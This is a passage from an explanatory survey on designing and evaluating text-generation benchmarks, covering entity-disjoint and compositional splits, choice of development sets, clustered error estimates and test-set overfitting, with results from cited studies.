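Most of these scores changed far less than on WebNLG. A restaurant's attributes vary between inputs in E2E, so the models had few stable facts to memorise. Apart from the name of a nearby place, which has 19 possible values, the other attributes have at most seven values each, and all the models had seen these many times. For the two delexicalised models, the new split was hardly different from the old one, because the placeholder hides the names that the researchers held out. Their BLEU was slightly higher, possibly because the new test set has more references per input, about 8.4 instead of 7.3.

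But the copying model lost 11 BLEU points, and its share of correct items fell by 13 percentage points. When the input named a coffee shop called Cocum, the output called it Fitzbillies, a name with 2,371 training examples. The original split contained almost nothing to memorise about Cocum, so this loss must come mainly from failing to copy an unfamiliar name. A copying model's lower score on new entities therefore does not by itself show that it had memorised facts about the old ones.

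### Referring to new entities

An entity-disjoint split is easier to make when each example has one target entity. In referring expression generation, a system decides how to mention something at a given point in a text, for example as "Acharya Institute of Technology", "the institute" or "it". Cao and Cheung (2019), in *Referring Expression Generation Using Entity Profiles*, used 78,901 mentions of 1,501 entities from WebNLG texts and split them in three ways. In the original split, every test entity also occurs in training. The random split assigns mentions by chance, so a few test entities are new. In the entity-separated split, every test entity is new.

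Cao and Cheung compared four systems. OnlyName always writes the entity's name. The Ferreira system uses a few features of the context to choose between a name, a pronoun and other forms. NeuralREG is a neural network that learns a separate vector for each entity, so it has no learned vector for a new entity. Their own network, ProfileREG, receives the first three sentences of the entity's Wikipedia page and can copy words from them. Each score is the percentage of outputs that match the human writer's expression.

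| System | Original | Random | Entity-separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlyName | 53.5 | 53.2 | 54.7 |
| Ferreira | 56.5 | 55.6 | 55.7 |
| NeuralREG | 74.1 | 71.6 | not applicable |
| ProfileREG | 74.7 | 75.3 | 60.6 |

OnlyName, which doesn't learn from the training data, scored about the same on all three splits, so the entity-separated test set doesn't seem to be harder in general. ProfileREG's 14-point drop is therefore good evidence that new entities are harder for it. Its lead over OnlyName shrank from 21 points on the original split to 6 on the entity-separated split. The random split didn't reveal this difficulty, because most of its test entities also occur in training.

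Cao and Cheung separated the training and test entities only as targets. Each example also includes the surrounding text, and a text about the astronaut Elliot See and his university provides examples with each as the target. If See is a test entity and the university is a training entity, his name can still occur in the training data. Because they allowed this overlap, they could separate 1,501 entities without losing any mentions. The score measures how well the system refers to entities that were never its targets in training, though it may have seen their names.

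They also trained ProfileREG on another division of the data and tested it separately on familiar and new entities. It was right for 71.8% of mentions of familiar entities and 67.7% of mentions of new ones. This 4-point gap understates the difference because the two groups have different mixes of expressions. Names are easier than descriptions, and they make up 82% of the mentions of new entities but only 71% of the mentions of familiar ones. Accuracy on names was 79.1% for familiar entities and 74.7% for new ones, while accuracy on descriptions was 48.7% and 20.5%. If new entities had had the same mix as familiar ones, ProfileREG's accuracy on them would have been about 62%, and the gap would have been 10 points. The matching in step 6 is meant to prevent this kind of distortion.

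The gap is far larger when the topic is new as well. *Non-neural Models Matter* (Same, Chen and van Deemter, 2022) tested ProfileREG on an extended version of the data whose unseen part comes from new topics. About 93% of the entities in that part don't occur in training, compared with less than 1% in the familiar part. ProfileREG was right for 68% of mentions in the familiar part and 13% in the unseen part, while a program with two simple rules for choosing between a pronoun and a name got about 54% on both. ProfileREG thus scored 61% on new entities from familiar topics and 13% when the topics were new too, though names left in Cao and Cheung's training texts may explain some of this difference. A benchmark that reported either figure as accuracy on "unseen entities" would be a poor guide to the other.

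Missing words matter in this task too. *Referring to what you know and do not know* (Cunha, Castro Ferreira and colleagues, 2020) added a copy mechanism and information about each entity's type and gender to NeuralREG. Removing the copy mechanism lowered accuracy only from 73% to 70% on familiar entities, but from 46% to 9% on unseen ones. The task is to produce a suitable expression, usually just a name, and not facts about the entity, so memorised facts are an unlikely explanation for such a large fall.

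The 46% is probably too high, because Same and colleagues found an error in the code that prepared the data. After they corrected it, two versions of the model scored 26% and 35% on unseen entities. They didn't test a version without copying, but its 9% couldn't fall much further.

Human ratings are mixed on how much these errors matter to readers. Cunha and colleagues had two linguists rate how well ProfileREG's texts matched the data, and the average fell from 4.5 out of 5 on familiar topics to 2.2 on new ones. Crowdworkers in a study by Same and colleagues rated the clarity of ProfileREG's texts at 5.8 out of 7 for familiar topics and 5.4 for new ones. The researchers found few significant differences between systems and suggested that WebNLG's short texts may not be suitable for telling them apart.

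### The costs of a stricter split

A stricter split can leave less data for training, which usually lowers the score. Lavertu and colleagues controlled for this by cutting their random split's training set to match the size of the strict split's. They measured how closely two models' predictions of a peptide's strength against bacteria correlated with laboratory results. A neural network's correlation fell from 0.66 on the random split to 0.51 on the strict split, and a simple linear model's fell from 0.60 to 0.52. The amount of training data can't explain these falls. The neural network's advantage also disappeared, so the random split would have led researchers to choose a more complex model that was no better for new families of peptide.

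Strict splits can also skew the topics. The largest groups fit only in the training data, so the test data come mostly from small groups, whose facts tend to be less common. Aharoni and Goldberg's fact-disjoint split of WebSplit keeps all million examples, but its test set contains only 37 of the dataset's 172 relations. All 37 also appear in the training data, but the other 135 are untested. Shimorina and Gardent matched input lengths in their fact-disjoint WebNLG, but they don't report matching its topics, so a different mix of topics may account for some of their best model's 8-point BLEU loss.

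Unfamiliar vocabulary is the hardest problem to avoid, because new entities nearly always bring new words. The builder should at least report the share of test words that occur in training, as Aharoni and Goldberg did. A fact-disjoint split also allows a better check, because some test inputs will contain new facts that involve only familiar names, such as a known astronaut and a known city that never appear together in training. Missing words can't lower the score on those inputs, so a low score there would be much stronger evidence that the model had relied on memorised facts.

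## Testing new combinations of familiar parts

A fact-disjoint split makes the test facts new. The opposite design keeps every fact familiar and makes only the combination new. Suppose the training data contain these two inputs about an invented pilot:

- (Ada Bell, birthplace, Lund), (Lund, country, Sweden)
- (Ada Bell, occupation, pilot), (Ada Bell, employer, Norrland Air)

A test input might contain two facts, (Ada Bell, birthplace, Lund) and (Ada Bell, occupation, pilot). The model has seen each fact and the words for it in training, but never the two together. It has to choose an order and join them, as in "Ada Bell, a pilot, was born in Lund." Researchers call the ability to handle such new combinations compositional generalisation.

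Unfamiliar relations and missing words can't explain a failure on this test, though they could on the fact-disjoint splits. But a model can still do well by recall. If it had stored "Ada Bell was born in Lund" and "Ada Bell is a pilot", it could print one after the other and get most of the credit, much as on the original WebSplit. A high score on new combinations therefore doesn't replace a fact-disjoint test.

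### One test set and two training sets

Xu and Wang (2024), in *SPOR*, built tests of this kind from WebNLG and the corrected version of E2E. They first dropped every test input containing a fact that doesn't occur in training. (In E2E, a "fact" is an attribute with its value, such as French food.) They then tested four abilities: handling new combinations, handling longer inputs, handling facts in a different order, and copying names and numbers from the input.

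To test new combinations, a program re-splits the data:

1. Pick an input as a candidate for the test set.
2. Find the other inputs that contain exactly one of its facts.
3. If these cover all the candidate's facts, and no training input already combines any two of them, put the candidate in the test set and the others in the training set.
4. Bar from the training set any input that contains two or more of the candidate's facts.
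5. Repeat until no inputs remain.

Xu and Wang also made a second training set for comparison by replacing some inputs with barred ones that combine the test facts. The test facts occur equally often in both training sets, 5,281 times in WebNLG and 3,298 times in E2E. The test is the same whichever set a model is trained on, so test difficulty can't explain a difference in results.

They fine-tuned six pre-trained models and scored them with PARENT, a metric that compares the output with both the input facts and the reference texts.

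| Model | WebNLG, combinations unseen | WebNLG, combinations seen | E2E, combinations unseen | E2E, combinations seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 66.14 | 66.54 | 49.19 | 52.76 |
| BART-large | 64.44 | 64.80 | 50.49 | 52.63 |
| GPT-2-large | 63.98 | 64.93 | 51.82 | 52.95 |
| T5-11b | 68.93 | 69.07 | 53.78 | 54.72 |
| Mistral-7b | 66.87 | 67.09 | 53.06 | 54.22 |
| Llama-2-13b | 65.87 | 66.18 | 51.28 | 53.35 |

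Every model did worse without the combinations, and Xu and Wang conclude that all of them are deficient in this ability. That seems too strong for WebNLG, where the gaps are all under one point and T5-11b's is not statistically significant. The gaps on E2E are larger, from 0.9 to 3.6 points, but the test set has only 156 inputs.

The two training sets also differ in input length. On E2E, the set with combinations has about 5.1 facts per input and the other has 4.0. The program tended to select long inputs for the test set, so training on longer inputs may account for some of the E2E gap. But the set with combinations has less than half as many examples, which should have lowered the scores from training on it.

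### Longer, reordered and masked inputs

The test of longer inputs uses a training set whose inputs have at most three, four or five facts, and test inputs that all have more. A comparison training set includes some longer inputs but has the same total number of facts. All the models again did worse when trained with the limit, by 0.1 to 5.1 points. GPT-2-large had the largest drop, on E2E with a limit of three facts.

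The order test gives a model the same facts twice in different random orders. T5-11b expressed exactly the right facts both times for 99% of inputs in each dataset, and GPT-2-large did so for 91% on WebNLG and 74% on E2E.

Xu and Wang then retrained the models on inputs whose facts were in the same order as in the reference text, and the models learned to follow the input order. The share of WebNLG inputs whose facts T5-11b arranged acceptably both times fell from 89% to 55%. Anyone building a dataset from sets of facts should therefore shuffle them, or a model can do well by copying an order that real inputs won't have.

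The copying test is the only one of the four that directly exposes recall. The researchers replaced names with labels such as "Entity 1", and numbers with labels such as "Value A". Because the labels are unfamiliar, the test shows whether a model has learned a rule. On WebNLG, the models handled the labels correctly in 78–89% of outputs, and most errors were omitted labels. On E2E, the three largest models handled them correctly in at least 97% of outputs, but BART-large did so in only 29%. In 58% of its outputs, BART-large left out a label and wrote a value such as a real price instead.

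None of these models has more than 13 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models now in use.

### Everyday concepts in new sets

The parts can be words instead of facts. *CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gave systems three to five everyday concepts, such as dog, frisbee, catch and throw, and asked for a sentence that used them all to describe an ordinary scene. No two concepts in a test input occur together in any training input.

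The test set differs from the training set in more than its combinations of concepts. About 9% of the distinct concepts in the test set never occur in training. The test inputs have four or five concepts, while 77% of the training inputs have three. The training texts are captions of images and videos, whereas crowdworkers wrote the test references. Without a comparison set like SPOR's, a low score can't be attributed to the new combinations alone.

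The best model, T5-large, used 95% of the concepts it received. It scored 28.9 on SPICE, which compares the objects and relations that two sentences describe, while human writers scored 52.4. Some models wrote that a dog throws a frisbee, an error that reflects poor common sense as much as poor composition.

The strongest later models include nearly all the concepts, but many smaller ones don't. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, tested 36 models on 192 of the four-concept inputs, each in all 24 possible orders. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters included 98.9% of the concepts, compared with 61.8% for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. When told to keep to the given order, the larger model used all four concepts in that order in 74.4% of its sentences, compared with 19%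 when the instructions didn't mention order. The remaining errors may arise because some orders are awkward to write or because the model ignores the instruction.

### Measuring how new the combinations are

SPOR and CommonGen treat a combination as either seen or unseen. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, measured newness by degree. They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds, and they look for splits in which the atoms are distributed alike in training and test data but the compounds are as different as possible. For either kind of item, the divergence between the two sets is

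D = 1 − Σ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α),

where pₖ is the share of item k in the training data and qₖ its share in the test data. D is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no items in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds, α is 0.1, so it matters much more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often.

Suppose a dataset has two question patterns, "Who…?" and "Did…?", and two verbs, "direct" and "produce". Half the training questions ask who directed a film, and half ask whether someone produced it. In the test set, half ask who produced a film, and half ask whether someone directed it. Each of these four atoms makes up a quarter of the atoms in both sets, so the atom divergence is 1 − 4 · (0.25^0.5 · 0.25^0.5) = 0. No compound occurs in both sets, so every term of the sum is zero and the compound divergence is 1.

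If the test set instead has equal numbers of all four compounds, the two familiar ones contribute 0.5^0.1 · 0.25^0.9 ≈ 0.268 each, and the compound divergence falls to 0.46. Changing the training shares to 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, so that every compound occurs in training, lowers the divergence to 0.02. A few training examples of a combination can therefore make a split far less divergent.

Keysers and colleagues applied this to CFQ, a collection of 239,357 questions that a model must translate into database queries. A program wrote the questions and queries from 443 rules. The rules are the atoms, and groups of rules applied together are the compounds. To make a split, another program fills the training and test sets one question at a time, always choosing the question that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. Three such splits had a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom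 divergence of 0.02.

Three kinds of network, trained from scratch, translated 97–99% of the questions correctly on a random split. On the divergent splits they averaged 15–19%, even though their roughly 96,000 training examples covered all the rules. The test queries were also somewhat longer than the training queries, but across many splits the difference in length accounted for only 11–22% of the variation in accuracy, while compound divergence accounted for 81–88%.

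Later methods have largely closed that gap of about 80 points. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) lists later results on the same three splits. A fine-tuned T5 with 3 billion parameters averaged 49.5%, and a network designed to learn grammars reached 90.9%. The paper's own method reached 95.0% without fine-tuning. It prompted Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, to break each question into simpler ones and translate those first, using examples from a pool of 1,000 training questions. On a sample from one split, Codex got 80.8% right from examples alone, without breaking the questions down.

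The same method scored 99.2% on *COGS* (2020). This benchmark has a stricter rule than CFQ because its new combinations must never occur in training.

Human-written data aren't generated from a known list of rules, so *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) takes atoms and compounds from the target query. For example, "longest" and "river" are atoms, and "longest(river)" is a compound. The paper's program swaps examples between the training and test sets to raise the compound divergence, as long as every atom occurs at least once in training. Someone building a data-to-text split could do the same, with facts as atoms and pairs of facts in one input as compounds.

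### Splitting by query instead of question

A dataset can also have many inputs that share one output. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, found this in datasets that pair questions with queries in SQL, a database language. Researchers had usually split these datasets by question, so "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" could be in the training data and "Who's the professor for next semester's CHEM 789?" in the test data, although their SQL queries differ only in the course.

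To see how much this helped, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues built a model that can only choose a query template from the training data and fill its slots with words from the question. They then made a second split that keeps all questions with the same query, apart from names and values, in the same part. The table gives the accuracy of the template model and of an encoder-decoder with copying.

| Dataset | Questions | Distinct queries | Template model, split by question | Copying model, split by question | Copying model, split by query |
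|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 4,570 | 211 | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| ATIS (flights) | 5,280 | 947 | 46% | 51% | 32% |
| GeoQuery | 877 | 246 | 57% | 71% | 20% |
| Restaurants | 378 | 23 | 95% | 100% | 4% |
| Scholar | 817 | 193 | 52% | 59% | 5% |
| Academic | 196 | 185 | 0% | 81% | 74% |

The template model scored 0% on every split by query because it can only reuse templates seen in training. On Advising, it beat the copying model when the data were split by question, so a high score on that split is no evidence that a model can compose a query. Academic has almost as many queries as questions, which leaves few templates to reuse, and the copying model lost only 7 points there when the data were split by query instead of by question.

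A template model is an easy way to check other datasets too. If a program that can only reuse training outputs does well, the split doesn't test composition. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues still recommend reporting results on both splits, because a system for a fixed set of requests mainly needs to handle different wordings.

Splitting by query doesn't guarantee that the combinations are very new. Keysers and colleagues tried a similar split on CFQ and measured a compound divergence of only 0.008, probably because CFQ's 34,921 query patterns share most of their pieces. The result also depends on what counts as the same query. Earlier splits hid only the values, according to *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025), so two queries with the same structure but different tables could end up in different parts of the split. That paper's split also hides table and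 column names.

### Combinations a pre-trained model may have met

All these splits control only the benchmark's own training data. Xu, Wang and Wang, two of whom wrote SPOR, argue in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) that this is no longer enough, because a model's pre-training data may already contain the "unseen" combinations. They call this problem combination leakage. The objection clearly applies to WebNLG, whose facts come from Wikipedia, and to CommonGen, whose concept sets come from published captions.

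Prior exposure seems to matter. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) replaced words in three datasets with meaningless strings and retrained their models. Accuracy fell sharply for pre-trained models but not for models trained from scratch. The pre-training data may have contained the same combinations, or the models may simply have benefited from learning the individual words during pre-training.

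Exposure to the test combinations during pre-training can't explain all of its benefit. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that models pre-trained only on other languages, or only on program code, still did better on English compositional tests than models trained from scratch. Their pre-training data can't have included the English combinations.

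A practical response is to test the same pre-trained model on both a random and a compositional split, as *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) does. The models in that study did much better on the random split, so any earlier exposure hadn't made the new combinations easy. SPOR's paired training sets allow the same comparison with less noise, because the test inputs don't change. But the comparison is informative only when it shows a clear gap. T5-11b lost 0.14 points on WebNLG, which could mean that it combines facts well or that it had seen the combinations before.

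Xu and colleagues propose a test that doesn't split the data. They show a model all 16 examples of an artificial task, in which each letter of a four-letter string determines four cells of a grid, and ask for a program that reproduces them. Programs are scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores for those that are correct and use a rule instead of listing the examples. When each letter controlled one row, o3-mini scored 96 and GPT-4o scored 0. None of the 11 models scored above 10 when the cells were scattered at random.

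This avoids the leakage problem, but stating a rule is a different ability from applying it. With half the examples held out, Qwen-Max filled in every missing grid correctly in the row version of the task, but its programs scored only 47. The paired comparison seems more useful for a benchmark of writing, where the model doesn't need to state its rules.

### Whether the results carry over

It is also unclear whether a model that does well on an artificial split will do well on other tests. Sun and colleagues ranked six models on 18 splits of four datasets and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning the same order. Rankings from two different splits had an average agreement of 0.22. Rankings from repeated training runs on the same split had an agreement of 0.76, so chance differences between runs explain only part of the disagreement.

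The source of the data mattered more than the method of splitting. Results on two human-written datasets had an average correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.19 for a human-written and a rule-generated dataset. Splits that used the same method on different data had a correlation of only 0.32. These correlations are rough because they come from six models, and none of the datasets involves writing ordinary text. Still, a builder who wants to know how well systems combine facts about footballers should split football data rather than rely on a ranking from CFQ.

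The study compared benchmarks only with one another, so it doesn't show how well any of them predicts performance in use. Later evidence suggests that this depends on the whole system as well as the model. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short versions of six tasks, such as finding passages in a long text, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Trained by itself, the model often did well on the short versions but improved much less on the long ones. They also trained it inside a program that let it write code to divide up the text and send the pieces to fresh copies of itself. Its scores on the long versions then closely followed those on the short ones, because each copy received a piece of familiar size. A data-to-text system could likewise pass a test of longer inputs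 by writing about two or three facts at a time, so researchers should report whether benchmark scores are for a model alone or inside such a program.

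## Choosing the development set and estimating the uncertainty

Researchers use the development score to decide when to stop training and which settings or prompts to keep. If the development data share facts with the training data, a version of the model that reproduces those facts from memory will score well, and the researchers may choose it over one that relies on its input.

On WebNLG, Shimorina and Gardent's copying model scored 10 BLEU points lower than their delexicalised model on new facts, but anyone choosing between the two on familiar facts would probably have picked the copying model.

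### Development data like training or like test

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, found an extreme case in COGS, a dataset for translating English sentences into logical formulas. The test sentences combine familiar parts in new ways, but the development sentences resemble the training data, and any reasonable network gets nearly all of them right. In the original COGS experiments, training stopped once development results stopped improving, and the model got 35% of the test sentences right. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original code, test accuracy rose to 65%. With further changes to the network, it reached 81%.

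The development score didn't help in choosing those changes. Three versions of the network that differed only in how they scaled the vectors for words and positions all scored 100% on the development set, but 62%, 78% and 80% on the test set. Csordás and colleagues had to look at test results to tell them apart, because COGS has no development set of new combinations. Their 81% may therefore be a little too high.

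A benchmark builder has three options, shown here for a test set of new entities:

| Development data | Effect on the choice of model | What a good test score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Like training (familiar entities) | Favours recall, or can't separate the candidates | The model handles new entities although nobody tuned it for them |
| Like test (new entities, but not those in the test set) | Favours whatever works on new entities | The model handles new entities after tuning on other new ones |
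| Both | Reveals the gap between the two, but uses more data | The same as the second option, if researchers choose on the new entities |

Tuning only on data like the training set supports the strictest claim about novelty, and CFQ's creators wanted researchers to do this. But it makes a low score hard to interpret, because researchers may have had a better version of the model and no way to identify it. The 2020 WebNLG data have this problem, because the development set contains only categories seen in training and most of the English test inputs don't resemble it.

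The second option suits most practical claims. The football league knows that new players will join, so it can hold some players out of the training set and tune on them. Those players must not appear in the test set, or the league would be tuning on the test entities.

The development and test sets each need their own new topics to support a claim about topics that nobody prepared for. For models that have to work in languages they weren't trained on, *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* (van der Goot, 2021) describes a similar proposal to tune on one new language and report results on the others.

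Csordás and colleagues recommend the third option, with a test set harder than the development set. If training inputs have up to three facts, for instance, the development inputs could have four or five and the test inputs six or seven. This seems the best choice when there is enough data.

### A separate set for stopping

Repeated use within a single project can make even a well-chosen development set unreliable. Researchers usually train a neural network over many passes through the training data, check the development score after each pass, and keep the best version. Because that version's score is the highest of many, it is too high for a fair comparison between finished models.

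van der Goot suspects that researchers have responded by comparing their models on the test data instead. In a random sample of 100 papers from the 2010 and 2020 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, half of the 2010 papers evaluated fewer than four of their own models on test data. Only a quarter of the 2020 papers were so sparing.

He proposes a fourth part, the tune set, for choosing the best version of a model within each training run. That leaves the development set for comparing models and examining their errors, and the test set for confirming the main result. He tried this with two parsers (programs that analyse the grammar of sentences) in nine languages. Adding the tune set often changed which settings came out best, but it did not significantly change test scores.

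In an addendum, van der Goot repeated the experiment with at most 2,000 training sentences and again reported no significant differences, although this is hard to reconcile with a 9-point rise in one parser's score on Chinese. The reason to use a tune set is therefore to make comparisons cleaner and use the test set less, not to produce better models. The drawback is small, because researchers can add the tune set to the training data for the final run. In an entity-disjoint benchmark, the tune set must also share no entities with the other splits.

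### One split, random splits or biased splits

Most benchmarks have one official split, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, studied part-of-speech taggers, which label each word with a category such as noun or verb. They chose nine taggers that had each set a record on the same split of Wall Street Journal articles, and got six to run. On that split, each tagger was significantly better than the one ranked below it.

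Gorman and Bedrick then trained and tested the six taggers on 20 random splits of the same sentences. The ranking stayed mostly the same, but the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS, ranked just below it, was significant on only one split. On OntoNotes, a re-annotated portion of the articles, the lead was never significant, and Stanford did worse than LAPOS on 14 of the 20 splits. Gorman and Bedrick conclude that the published improvement was not genuine, and recommend testing on several random splits.

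The evidence on the original annotations is weaker than "one in twenty" sounds. The researchers used a stricter significance threshold for the random splits to account for running 20 tests, and Stanford did worse than LAPOS on only two of the splits. But Stanford's initial lead was just 0.13 percentage points. In a follow-up, *Is the Best Better?*, Szymański and Gorman (2020) estimated an 82% probability that the two taggers are equivalent for practical purposes.

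Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, objected that random splits make models look too good. They compared four ways of testing on seven tasks: a random split, a split that put the longest sentences in the test set, an "adversarial" split that made the test data as different from the training data as possible, and new data from a similar source. The table gives the share of a simple baseline's errors that the model removed. The baseline guesses at random, except in headline generation, where it copies the input. (The seventh task used a different measure.)

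| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Adversarial split | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a word from a sentence vector | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline generation | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
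| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

The random split overstated performance on new data in all seven tasks, and even the adversarial split did so in four. Rankings could also change, since removing one layer from the tagger lowered its score on random splits but raised it on new data. Søgaard and colleagues therefore recommend several independent test sets, or several biased splits if nobody can collect new data.

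Headline generation is the only writing task, and its results support biased splits less. The adversarial split underestimated performance by about as much as the random split overestimated it. The dataset's standard split came closest, at 0.073.

The two sides are partly estimating different things. A random split estimates performance on more sentences from the same source, whereas the new tagging data came from Xinhua, a Chinese news agency. Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, tested this more directly on the task of dividing words into meaningful parts, such as "avocado" and "s", in 19 languages. They set aside some words as new data, then made random and adversarial splits of the rest. When they chose the new words at random, random splits predicted the scores on them almost exactly and adversarial splits were too pessimistic.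 When they chose the new words to differ from the rest, both kinds of split were too optimistic, by 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1 for random splits and 0.09 for adversarial ones.

So the best split is the one that resembles the data the claim is about. Rankings of the four models carried over to new words slightly more often from random splits than from the other kind, 91% of the time against 90% for randomly chosen words and 79% against 76% for different ones. These gaps are too small to show which kind of split preserves rankings better, and all the new words came from the same datasets.

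Random splits can also put sentences from the same document in both the training and test sets, which is a weakness for a benchmark of facts. Gorman and Bedrick noticed that "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training document of the standard split but only once in the test set. Shuffling sentences would scatter that document across both sets. As van der Goot points out, this gives a model an unrealistic advantage, and if every paper uses its own splits, nobody can compare results between papers.

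A builder can avoid both problems by publishing several splits, each made by randomly assigning whole groups of connected inputs. This keeps the facts or entities separate and shows how much a ranking depends on which ones are in the test set.

### Counting entities instead of examples

Each score also needs a margin of error. The usual standard error for a share p of correct outputs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which assumes n independent examples. Ten texts about one footballer aren't independent, because a model that garbles her name in one will probably garble it in the others.

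Suppose the test set has n examples, with m for each entity, and r is the correlation between the scores of two examples about the same entity. If a single score has variance σ², the average for one entity has variance σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m. Averaging over n/m independent entities divides this by n/m, so the test score has variance σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/n. That is as precise as a score from

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

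independent examples. With 1,000 examples, 10 per entity and r = 0.5, the denominator is 5.5 and the effective sample is about 182. If the model gets 80% right, the 95% margin of error is 5.8 percentage points instead of 2.5.

Writing more texts about the same entities barely increases the effective sample size. Going from 10 to 20 texts for each of the 100 entities raises it only from 182 to 190, and it can't exceed 200 however many texts are added. Doubling the number of entities to 200, with 10 texts each, would raise it to 364.

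Correlations this high do occur. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on benchmarks whose questions come in groups. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats each maths problem in ten languages. The last column gives the effective sample size calculated from his figures.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective sample |
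|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,040 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,850 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

For DROP, the figures imply an r of roughly 0.5. Even a tiny correlation can matter if the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.0002 in one comparison on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 categories, and that correlation raised the variance by 19%.

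The formula is an approximation for groups of similar size, and it requires an estimate of r. Miller recommends calculating the clustered standard error directly. In a slightly simplified form, it is

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² ),

where s_ic is the score of example i about entity c and s̄ is the average score. Errors that go the same way within an entity add up before squaring, so they count for more. To compare two models on the same test set, the researcher uses the difference between their scores on each example instead of s_ic.

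BLEU needs another method because it pools word counts over the whole test set instead of averaging scores. The bootstrap works for any metric:

1. List the entities in the test set, or the source documents if the examples come from documents.
2. Draw the same number of them at random with replacement, so that some occur twice and others not at all.
3. Take every example about each one drawn, and calculate BLEU on the result.
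4. Repeat a thousand times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

If an input mentions several entities, the researcher can draw whole connected groups instead. The unit has to fit the claim. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) resampled MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by subject instead of by question, and MMLU's median share of the variance in a combined score rose from 9.0% to 86.7%. The first figure suits a claim about more questions on the same subjects, and the second suits a claim about a wider range of subjects.

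The bootstrap fails when there are few groups to draw from. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 maths problems from a collection in which each template has many variants. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the model's true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised that to 85%. In a benchmark of programming tasks, intervals made by resampling whole code repositories contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and 0% with one.

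Qiu got better results by estimating r from other data and widening the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)r). These intervals contained the true score 93–98% of the time when the maths score was the model's average success rate. This fell to 76% for ten templates when the model got credit for solving a problem in any of 16 attempts. Collecting more entities is safer than relying on this correction.

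### How a test set wears out

A small effective sample also makes a test set easier to overfit. If a researcher tries forty equally good models and reports the best test score, that score will be about 2.2 standard errors too high on average, assuming the models' errors are independent. At 80% accuracy, the excess is 2.7 percentage points for 1,000 independent examples but 6.4 for an effective sample of 182. Real models make many of the same errors, so the actual inflation is smaller.

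Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on image and language classification tasks to measure how much tuning on the test set raises accuracy. For each kind of model, they tried 30 hyperparameter settings and compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on the validation (development) set. Choosing on the test set raised accuracy by 0.1–0.2 points on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 and by 1.0–1.6 points on MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases. These gains were usually smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and the rankings barely changed.

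Fregonara and colleagues drew their validation and test sets at random from the same data, though, and often the same settings won on both. This is reassuring for a random split, but not for a benchmark where only the test set has new entities or combinations. On COGS, test scores showed large differences that development scores had not, so tuning on the test set could matter much more. The study also covered only one search at a time, not years of reuse by a whole field.

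The evidence on long-term reuse is fairly encouraging. Other researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found lower accuracy but much the same rankings. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) also cites a study that compared the public rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions with the final rankings on separate data, and found little sign of severe overfitting.

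Leaderboards that report many scores may need larger test sets to stay reliable. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that if a leaderboard tracks only the best value of a single score, the test set needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. If the leaderboard has enough separate criteria and users can weight them as they like, the test set must grow with √k in the worst case. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would then require a test set ten times as large, compared with twice as large for a single score. This applies even if the test examples stay hidden, because each published result reveals something about them.

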